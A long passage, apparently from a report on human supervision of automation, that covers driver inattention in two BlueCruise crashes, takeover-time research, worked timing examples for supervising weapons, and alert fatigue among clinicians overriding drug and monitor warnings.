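Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) brings together studies of drivers using partial automation (Level 2). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, conducted several of them with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

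In four-week field trials, Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025) found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more when the automation was on than when they drove themselves. Other researchers found that drivers also looked away from the road for longer at a time. The 2025 study compared two generations of one manufacturer's system. The newer generation could steer for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time on other activities, which is roughly what the 1993 experiment would lead one to expect.

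A weakness of these comparisons is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and they may choose quiet, easy roads where they would look at a phone anyway. The difference between generations is harder to explain this way, although drivers may also have used the newer system on different roads.

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed regular users of driving systems from three manufacturers. Users of all three said they were more likely to do something else while the system was driving than while driving manually, and they believed it was safer to do so. Although all three systems required constant supervision, the share of users who felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Users who felt more comfortable also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving, though a survey can't establish which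 came first.

Warnings do not seem to do much to keep drivers watching. Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel and warned them whenever they let go. On average, drivers triggered a first warning every 3.2 miles, or roughly every three minutes at 60 mph, which suggests that many took the warning as a cue to touch the wheel briefly. In an extreme case, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, in 2016 after a trip in which his car drove itself for 37 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

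The NTSB has named inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance as a cause of every partial-automation crash it has investigated. These findings are somewhat circular, because in several cases the agency inferred that a driver had disengaged from the failure to respond to an obvious hazard, then used that disengagement to explain the failure. Like the Tempe report, these cases also leave out the crashes that attentive drivers prevented.

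### The two BlueCruise crashes

The agency had better data for two crashes in 2024 because both cars had a camera aimed at the driver's face. Each car was a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

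The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway, and the Ford hit it at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and told police he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

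In the last five seconds, he looked like this:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

By that count, the driver looked at the road for one second and at the screen for four, although elsewhere in the same document the NTSB says he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds. The car travelled about 175 feet during his longest look at the screen. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

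The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level between 0.14 and 0.19, above the legal limit of 0.08. Another car may have hidden the stopped cars from view until it swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash.

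According to the monitoring software, the Philadelphia driver looked at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a still image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The software recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera sat on the steering column and could not capture a phone held above it.

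The driver's intoxication makes the Philadelphia crash weak evidence about complacency. Drunk drivers also hit stationary cars when they aren't using automation, and the NTSB blamed alcohol, probable phone use, speeding and overreliance on the system. The San Antonio crash is much better evidence because the driver, who had a clean record and apparently understood the system, had enough time to see the Honda and did not react.

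Neither Ford driver could count on the car to compensate. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignored vehicles that it had not detected moving, because Ford worried that it would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake unnecessarily. Uber had made a similar trade-off in Tempe. Ford's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford did not expect that generation of the system to recognise stationary vehicles reliably at night and at highway speed. The driver therefore had to watch for stopped vehicles, and months of smooth driving behind moving traffic would not have shown that the car might miss them.

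### What reminders and cameras can do

BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If they ignored the warnings, it sounded more urgent ones and eventually slowed the car. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat, spending 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without a warning.

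Reminders do get people to look back at the road, but sometimes only briefly. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each would have stopped only once he looked at the road. Three seconds after the later alert, he was looking at the screen again. The NTSB says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because the look away that triggered the earlier alert began at least 34 seconds before impact. Counting only the time within the last 30 seconds gives a minimum of about 10 to 13 seconds.

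Stricter monitoring already exists. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets these requirements for its top ratings:

| | Ford's system in 2022 | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds out of 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the timer for repeated looks | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
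| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under these rules, the San Antonio driver would have received his warnings for long looks away from the road at least two seconds earlier. The count of repeated looks might have triggered another warning in time, but he may have reset it by watching the road for two seconds between alerts. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, and its road-safety regulator is still working out how to test whether monitoring removes distraction.

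Locking drivers out of the system after they ignore repeated warnings gives them a stronger reason to comply. But a lockout can only penalize lapses that the camera detects. The Ford software detected no lapse by either driver in the last five seconds, so nothing they did in that time would have triggered a lockout.

Better cameras would catch more drivers using phones, but they cannot show whether a driver who is looking at the road has noticed a hazard. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies of how quickly people recognise road hazards. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second of video to detect most of them. When only one scene in a hundred contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time, even though they were looking straight at them. As in Mackworth's experiments, people's expectations affected what they reported.

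Some drivers studied by Victor and colleagues (2018) had their eyes on a threat and their hands on the wheel but did not act because they expected the automation to deal with it. Measuring posture or gaze is therefore not enough to certify supervision. An armed force could easily fit an eye-tracker to a weapon operator's console and record that the operator was looking at the target when the weapon fired, but the recording would not establish that the operator was considering whether to stop it from firing.

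The NTSB argues that manufacturers should keep drivers involved in the driving instead of relying on warnings. Some cars share the steering with the driver, who can nudge the wheel without switching the system off. These cars hold their lane a little less precisely. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that their drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Shared steering only works if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it would rule out the hands-free driving that Ford was selling. The added task must also keep drivers' attention on the road, unlike Uber's tablet, which drew its operators' eyes away from it.

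Weapon designers could involve operators in similar ways, for example by having them track targets themselves or by inserting simulated errors for them to catch. Laboratory results give some support to inserting errors, since people who train with frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare. But every simulated error takes some of the operator's time, and the operator may have very little during an engagement.

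## How long it takes to regain control and understanding

A supervisor whose attention has drifted can still prevent harm if they have time to refocus. Driving researchers measure "takeover time", the time from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first intervenes. Most of their studies concern conditional automation (Level 3), in which the driver does not have to watch the road.

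### The steps of a takeover

Taking over means perceiving that something is wrong, making sense of it, choosing a response, getting into position and acting, according to Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. A weapon's supervisor would go through similar steps:

| Step | Driver | Weapon's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears an alarm or senses that something is wrong | The same |
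| Look | Turns from a phone to the road | Finds the right track or image on the screen |
| Understand | Works out what surrounds the car and what will happen next | Works out what the weapon is about to hit and who is nearby |
| Choose | Brakes or changes lane | Lets the attack continue, delays it or stops it |
| Act | Moves the pedal or wheel | Sends the command |

These steps overlap, and a driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver knows what is on the road. Gold and Bengler (2014) found that drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, and suggests that this movement is largely a reflex.

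Drivers take longer to understand a situation when more is happening around them. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.6 seconds to intervene in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A driver has to rebuild what psychologists call "situation awareness", an understanding of what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

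People can also regain control without understanding what has gone wrong, so takeover time alone is not enough to judge how well they did. In his doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Alexander Eriksson discusses the example of Air France flight 447. In 2009 its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the probes that measured airspeed. One pilot promptly announced that he had the controls. But the cockpit displays did not show that the probes had frozen, neither pilot worked out the cause, and their actions made the situation worse until the aircraft crashed.

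### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested how drivers respond to different amounts of warning. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h, gave them a visual task on a tablet, and told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers got this warning five seconds before they would collide, and half got it seven seconds before. A comparison group drove the same route manually.

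| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Average peak acceleration, automated group | 0.69 g | 0.58 g |
| Average peak acceleration, manual group | 0.29 g | 0.18 g |

Drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner but generally drove worse. They braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less often. Three of the 15 whose results counted stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers changed lane without looking over their shoulder to make sure the next lane was empty, although it was.

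The evidence that two more seconds improved drivers' handling of the car is weak, because the difference in acceleration between the two groups using automation was not statistically significant. The contrast with manual drivers is clearer. Drivers using automation who had seven seconds' warning braked or steered about twice as hard as manual drivers who had five, even though both groups had about the same amount of time left when they acted. The manual drivers had been following the traffic and already knew much of what the others had to find out. Only five manual drivers were included in that comparison, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

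More recent work also treats understanding as something response speed doesn't measure. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used drivers' situation awareness and spare mental capacity to predict how well they would take over in a simulator. The two played different, complementary roles in the predictions.

### Average times and what changes them

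Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, people braked for a red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and took over about a third of the way through it.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

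| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

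The figures for traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. A handheld device has a large effect because the driver has to put it down and move an arm to the wheel. A weapon's operator whose hands are already on the controls would avoid this delay but would still have to work out what was happening.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors, adjust their seat and wait for a good moment. Takeover time therefore reflects drivers' choices as well as their abilities, and a very short one may only mean that the situation was urgent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for short takeover times, but should give drivers enough time.

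To see what people do without a deadline, Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph. In one drive they watched the road, and in another they read a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them either to resume control or to hand it back, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis compares the results with those of 25 earlier papers, most of which had studied urgent takeovers:

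| Takeover time | Earlier papers | No deadline, watching | No deadline, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Shortest | 1.1 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Longest | 15.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

The earlier papers mostly reported averages, so the table understates how much drivers in those studies varied. Some of the longest waits may have been sensible caution. But if people who can choose when to take over wait two to four seconds longer than people in an emergency, the emergency figures show how fast people can act, not how much time they would like to understand the scene first.

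### Why slow responses matter more than average ones

A supervisor who is fast on average still fails whenever they respond too slowly. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because they cannot fall below zero but some people take several times as long as the average. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues warn in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that designing for the average driver therefore excludes many drivers.

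Suppose designers took their figures from an experiment that Liang and colleagues include in their review. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve (a common shape for response times, with a long slow tail), we can estimate how many would miss a given deadline:

| Time allowed | Share of drivers who have not yet acted |
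|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10.3 seconds | 1% |

These drivers had plenty of time, and would probably have acted faster if they'd had less. The table therefore overstates how many would have missed the shorter deadlines, though the BMW experiment suggests that hurrying would have made their responses worse.

However, the curve understates the worst cases. It doesn't apply to somebody who has fallen asleep. Researchers have also excluded people who never reacted from their averages, as Zhang and colleagues point out, although these are the people a designer most needs to know about. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their own averages to predict crashes or to set a standard safe warning time.

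### Drivers who know that a request is coming

Participants in these experiments usually have good reason to expect a request to take control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each driver took back control nine times, and so had practised eight times before the last request. Although a memory task kept drivers busy, every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, when the car was seven seconds from a collision.

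A supervisor who has waited months for a first failure has no earlier takeover to learn from and can't anticipate when one will be needed. Estimates by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of experience adds about a second to the time needed to take over, and the inability to anticipate adds another half second. The real delay could be longer, because most experiments are too short for drivers to become bored, tired or complacent. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma made this criticism in 2021, according to Visual Expert, a consultant's website.

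But drivers often resume control faster on real roads than in simulators. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) repeated the simulator task that had no deadline on a British motorway, with 12 drivers in a Tesla. The median time to resume control was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 in the simulator, and the longest was 15.4. The drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could also take over by braking or steering, while those in the simulator had to press a button on a tablet, which may account for some of the difference. Google reported that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to resume control, over 272 failures of the automation.

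The road results suggest that simulators do not always overstate how quickly people respond, and that trained supervisors who are paying attention can respond very quickly. This is encouraging for weapon crews. But a takeover time can be recorded only when somebody takes over, so an average like Google's leaves out any hazard that a test driver never noticed. The Tempe operator, also a professional, had responded promptly to an announced disengagement earlier in her trip, before the crash.

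### When no alarm sounds

Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request to take over. In direct comparisons, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds sooner when they received a request. This difference probably understates the value of a request outside the laboratory, because many participants who received none were supervising partial automation and knew that they had to watch the road. A person who is looking elsewhere might never notice a failure that comes without a request.

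Eriksson's thesis describes two worrying results. Merat and colleagues (2014) switched the automation off without warning, and drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. In an earlier experiment by Stanton and colleagues (1997), more than a third of drivers did not regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed.

Automation can also conceal a problem until very little time is left. In January 1997, ice built up on the wings of Comair flight 3272 as it approached Detroit with 29 people aboard. The aircraft began to roll left, and for several seconds the autopilot countered the roll by steering right. No alarm sounded when the bank passed 25 degrees, the most the autopilot would command. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The pilots steered against the roll within one second of the disconnection but could not save the aircraft,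 because they had needed a warning earlier, while the autopilot was still countering the roll.

An alarm on a weapon can report a broken sensor or a lost communication link. But nothing will trigger it if the software misidentifies a school bus as a military truck with high confidence, so the supervisor has to notice that mistake without help.

### Comparing the time needed with the time available

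For supervision to work, the time available must exceed the sum of the steps plus the time the machine needs to obey:

**T > t(notice) + t(look) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) + t(machine)**

T starts when the problem first becomes detectable, even if nobody has detected it, and ends when nobody can still prevent the harm. The machine's time matters because a car takes a couple of seconds to brake from city speeds, and a missile in flight needs time to receive a command and turn away. Since the time for each step varies, the inequality should hold on nearly every occasion, not just on average.

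Liang and colleagues propose a similar rule for cars, in which the warning's lead time should equal the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They add that if a warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

#### An incoming missile

In an example with invented numbers, an air-defence operator must approve each launch. Radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying at 600 metres per second. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 6 km from the defended site. The radar and launcher together take 8 seconds.

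The missile takes (30 − 6) ÷ 0.6 = 40 seconds to reach the 6 km line, and the interceptor needs 6 ÷ 0.9 = 6.7 seconds to get there. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time and the machine's 8 seconds leaves the operator about 25 seconds.

Suppose an operator who has been thinking about something else needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 2 to find the track, 10 to understand it, 5 to choose and 1 to press the button. That makes 20 seconds, so they have 5 to spare. If the radar detects the missile at 20 km instead, the operator has only about 9 seconds and will be too late. They will also be too late if the radar detects the missile at 30 km but it flies at 1,000 metres per second.

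An operator who has followed the track from the start needs only the final 6 seconds, for choosing and acting, and can meet the deadline in all three cases. A lapse in attention could therefore add 14 seconds to the response here, far more than the one or two seconds between operators with fast and slow manual reactions. Much of those 14 seconds should go into confirming that the track is a missile, since American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

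An operator who could veto an interception instead of having to approve it would gain a few seconds while the interceptor was in flight, if the interceptor could receive an abort command.

#### A strike on a building

Suppose software proposes a strike on a fixed target, a building it has identified as an arms store. A reviewer needs 30 minutes to check the evidence, find out who is inside and consider the likely harm to people nearby. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer can properly check 16 such proposals.

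If the software produces 96 proposals per shift and the commander wants an answer to all of them, a single reviewer has five minutes for each, 25 minutes less than the review requires. Only the commander's demand causes this shortage, and the commander could remove it by assigning six reviewers, considering fewer targets or letting proposals wait. An air-defence operator has none of these options once the missile is in the air.

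Sometimes the decision to strike a building has a real deadline, for example because fighters are firing rockets from it or a particular person inside is about to leave. A commander who says there is no time should be able to point to a reason like these, rather than to the length of the queue of targets.

Allowing more time for the review doesn't remove every short deadline. Civilians may enter the building after the reviewer has finished, so somebody needs to look again just before the strike and while the weapon is on its way. If a guided bomb takes 40 seconds to fall and the crew can divert it until the last 10, a person watching live video has 30 seconds to notice a family at the door, understand what they are seeing and send the command.

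Armed forces can lengthen some of those deadlines too. Gold and colleagues note that a driver's time to take over depends on how far the car's sensors reach and how fast engineers let it travel. In the missile example, detecting the missile at 30 km instead of 20 km gave the operator almost three times as long. A commander may be able to gain those 10 km by moving a radar forward, but the enemy still chooses the missile's speed. When the target is a building, the commander sets most of the timetable until the bomb is released.

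## Why clinicians dismiss most computer warnings

An alarm helps a supervisor take over sooner, but only if the supervisor acts on it. In hospitals, clinicians dismiss most computer warnings. Researchers call the share they dismiss without following the "override rate". "Alert fatigue" is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have seen many false or unimportant ones.

### A prescription and a heart alarm

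Suppose a doctor switches a hospital patient from heparin injections, which prevent blood clots, to an anticoagulant tablet. The prescribing software finds heparin among the patient's recent drugs and interrupts the order with a warning, because taking both drugs at once can cause serious bleeding. The doctor knows that the injections have stopped, picks a reason such as "will monitor" from a list, and carries on. A pharmacist may review the decision later.

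This pair of drug types accounted for almost half of the 38,409 "very severe" interaction warnings at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of all 38,409 warnings. Many warnings were false because the software checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period and didn't account for facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one reviewed override in 40 led a prescriber to take a pharmacist's advice.

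*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is a study of every bedside monitor alarm over 31 days in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. One alarm was for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Six of the patient's seven heart traces seemed to show it, but the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the patient's blood pressure had not changed. Of the three main limb traces, only the normal one did not use the right-arm electrode, so the researchers concluded that the patient was probably right-handed and doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen usually displayed only two traces, and the normal one was not among them. A nurse at the bedside could have seen what the patient was doing, but a nurse elsewhere would have heard the same beeps that signal a stopped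 heart.

The units' monitors produced 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Real alarms seldom called for treatment either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 502 were real, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Leaving out the patient with the device, about one alarm in 300 signalled one of these episodes.

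### Why an override is not always a mistake

Clinicians have dismissed warnings at high rates for as long as researchers have measured it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite an influential 2006 review which found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies published between 2000 and 2019.

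*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found that clinicians overrode 90% of drug-interaction warnings. An unreviewed preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a pooled rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. With that much variation, a pooled average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. For example, Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 warnings (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018).

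These figures don't measure how often doctors are wrong, because dismissing a false warning is the right decision. To measure that, researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to read the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatients. They examined 157,483 warnings and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to a summary of *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Combining their judgments with the override rates that Poly and colleagues list for the same study shows how little an override rate reveals:

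| | Allergy warnings | Kidney-related warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 77% | 78% |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | 92% | 12% |
| Wrong overrides per 100 warnings | 6 | 69 |

Clinicians dismissed allergy and kidney-related warnings equally often, but they were wrong to do so roughly eleven times as often with the kidney-related ones. In a later study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018) likewise found that clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss allergy warnings but usually wrong to dismiss kidney-related ones.

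In 2017 and 2018, clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode every one of 37,100 warnings to change a dose because of a patient's kidneys, EHRIntelligence reported. Researchers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, which leaves 9.5 wrong overrides per 100 warnings. The Brigham clinicians made far fewer mistakes per warning than the outpatient clinicians who ignored 78%, because the Brigham warnings were much worse, with only 12.5% of them appropriate.

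But those clinicians still dismissed most of the correct warnings. Of every 100 warnings, 12.5 were correct, and clinicians wrongly dismissed 9.5. If those 9.5 were all correct, clinicians dismissed about three-quarters of the correct warnings. Because nearly nine warnings in ten were wrong, a clinician could be right nearly nine times in ten by dismissing every warning.

The share of overrides of interaction warnings that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected. Reviewers within a study usually agree, but each team writes its own criteria, which probably explains some of the variation. Many researchers don't assess appropriateness at all. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported appropriateness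 and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, which would separate it from sensible dismissal.

Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for harm, and all five found that inappropriate overrides were associated with more injuries from drugs. In one, an intensive care study, a possible or definite injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most of those injuries were only possibly caused by the drug.

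The evidence on missed monitor alarms comes largely from individual deaths. In a case reported in the press in 2010, a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. That conclusion relies on what the nurses remembered, but investigators probably have no other way to establish that somebody had stopped noticing a sound.

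It is less clear that following more warnings would help. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight suitable studies and described the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

### When most warnings are false

A warning system can be accurate and still produce mostly false warnings if the problem it looks for is rare. The share of warnings that are correct is called the "positive predictive value", or PPV. It depends on three quantities:

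- Sensitivity: the share of real problems that trigger a warning. (This is the medical meaning of the word, not the d′ of signal detection theory.)
- Specificity: the share of harmless cases that trigger no warning.
- The base rate, p: the share of all cases that are real problems.

**PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]**

The top of the fraction counts correct warnings, and the bottom counts all warnings. Here are the results for 100,000 prescriptions and software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

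| | 1 in 100 is dangerous | 1 in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 950 | 95 |
| False warnings | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 2% |

The software is equally good in both columns. Nearly all prescriptions are harmless in both cases, so the number of false warnings hardly changes, but there are far fewer real problems to find.

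Ignoring such warnings can be reasonable. If checking one takes a minute, a clinician needs about six minutes to find each real problem in the first column and 54 minutes in the second. Fifty-four minutes is worth spending to prevent a death but not mild nausea, particularly when other patients are waiting. In the San Francisco units, spending one minute on each audible alarm would have taken more than three hours per bed per day.

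Clinicians make mistakes when they apply what they have learned about warnings in general to a particular warning. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be "probability matching", or responding to warnings about as often as responding is useful. If a clinician heeds 16% of warnings but can't tell correct ones from false ones, they will heed only 16% of the correct ones. In the first column, the software would flag 950 of the 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, and the clinician would act on about 150 of those warnings.

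*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can also become a habit that involves no judgment. Data from Ancker and colleagues are consistent with this. After clinicians overrode a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient within the year. They were probably right again in most cases. But a patient's kidneys can fail between two prescriptions, making a previously false warning correct without changing how it looks.

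### Overload and learned distrust

Clinicians might dismiss warnings because they have too much to process, in which case they need fewer interruptions. They might also have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, and then the warnings need to be more accurate.

Ancker and colleagues looked for signs of overload in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The data covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. This looks like overload, but the study compared different clinicians, so it doesn't establish that the same person accepts fewer reminders when more appear. The number of patients and visits per year made no difference, which is some evidence against overload, but annual totals don't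 measure how rushed clinicians are during a visit.

Smaller studies that Ancker and colleagues cite give overload more support. Miller and colleagues found that the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant warnings that appeared at the same time. Baseman and colleagues found that each extra public-health message per week lowered by 41% the odds that clinicians would remember a message's content.

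Clinicians accept some kinds of warning far more often than others. Learned distrust explains this better than overwhelm does, because people too overwhelmed to read warnings would dismiss every kind. The New York clinicians typically accepted about one reminder in five but fewer than one drug warning in 100. The contrast was even greater in a group of intensive care units in the review by Poly and colleagues, where clinicians overrode 97% of kidney-related warnings but 2% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

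Clinicians' responses to repeated warnings, which seldom contain anything new, also fit the distrust explanation. In New York, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of clinicians accepting an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug. If a patient has already taken a drug safely, that is evidence against the warning, and clinicians often have this evidence when the software doesn't take it into account.

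Clinicians can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued by them. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't get effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

Simply seeing a warning many times may matter less. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and for only one of them, a flu-vaccine reminder, did acceptance peak early and then drop. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But in another trial they cite, the response rate to notices about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

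Distrust seems to explain most of the dismissals. Overload may matter more in the dangerous ones, because a clinician facing a screen full of trivial warnings is less likely to notice a serious one. Ancker and colleagues could not test this because they had no way to review a million warnings by hand and determine which overrides were mistakes.

### What redesign can and cannot fix

One remedy is to show fewer warnings, but when one children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction warnings, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%. Choosing which warnings to retire is also difficult. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* that turning warnings off across a whole hospital was problematic, because physicians' knowledge of drugs varied, and so did how routinely wards monitored patients. For example, staff who already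 check for a side effect don't need a warning about it, but staff on other wards may.

Some warnings can be removed with little loss. About a quarter of the New York reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year. In San Francisco, one patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. A nurse could have prevented many of the alarms by raising the limit to 150.

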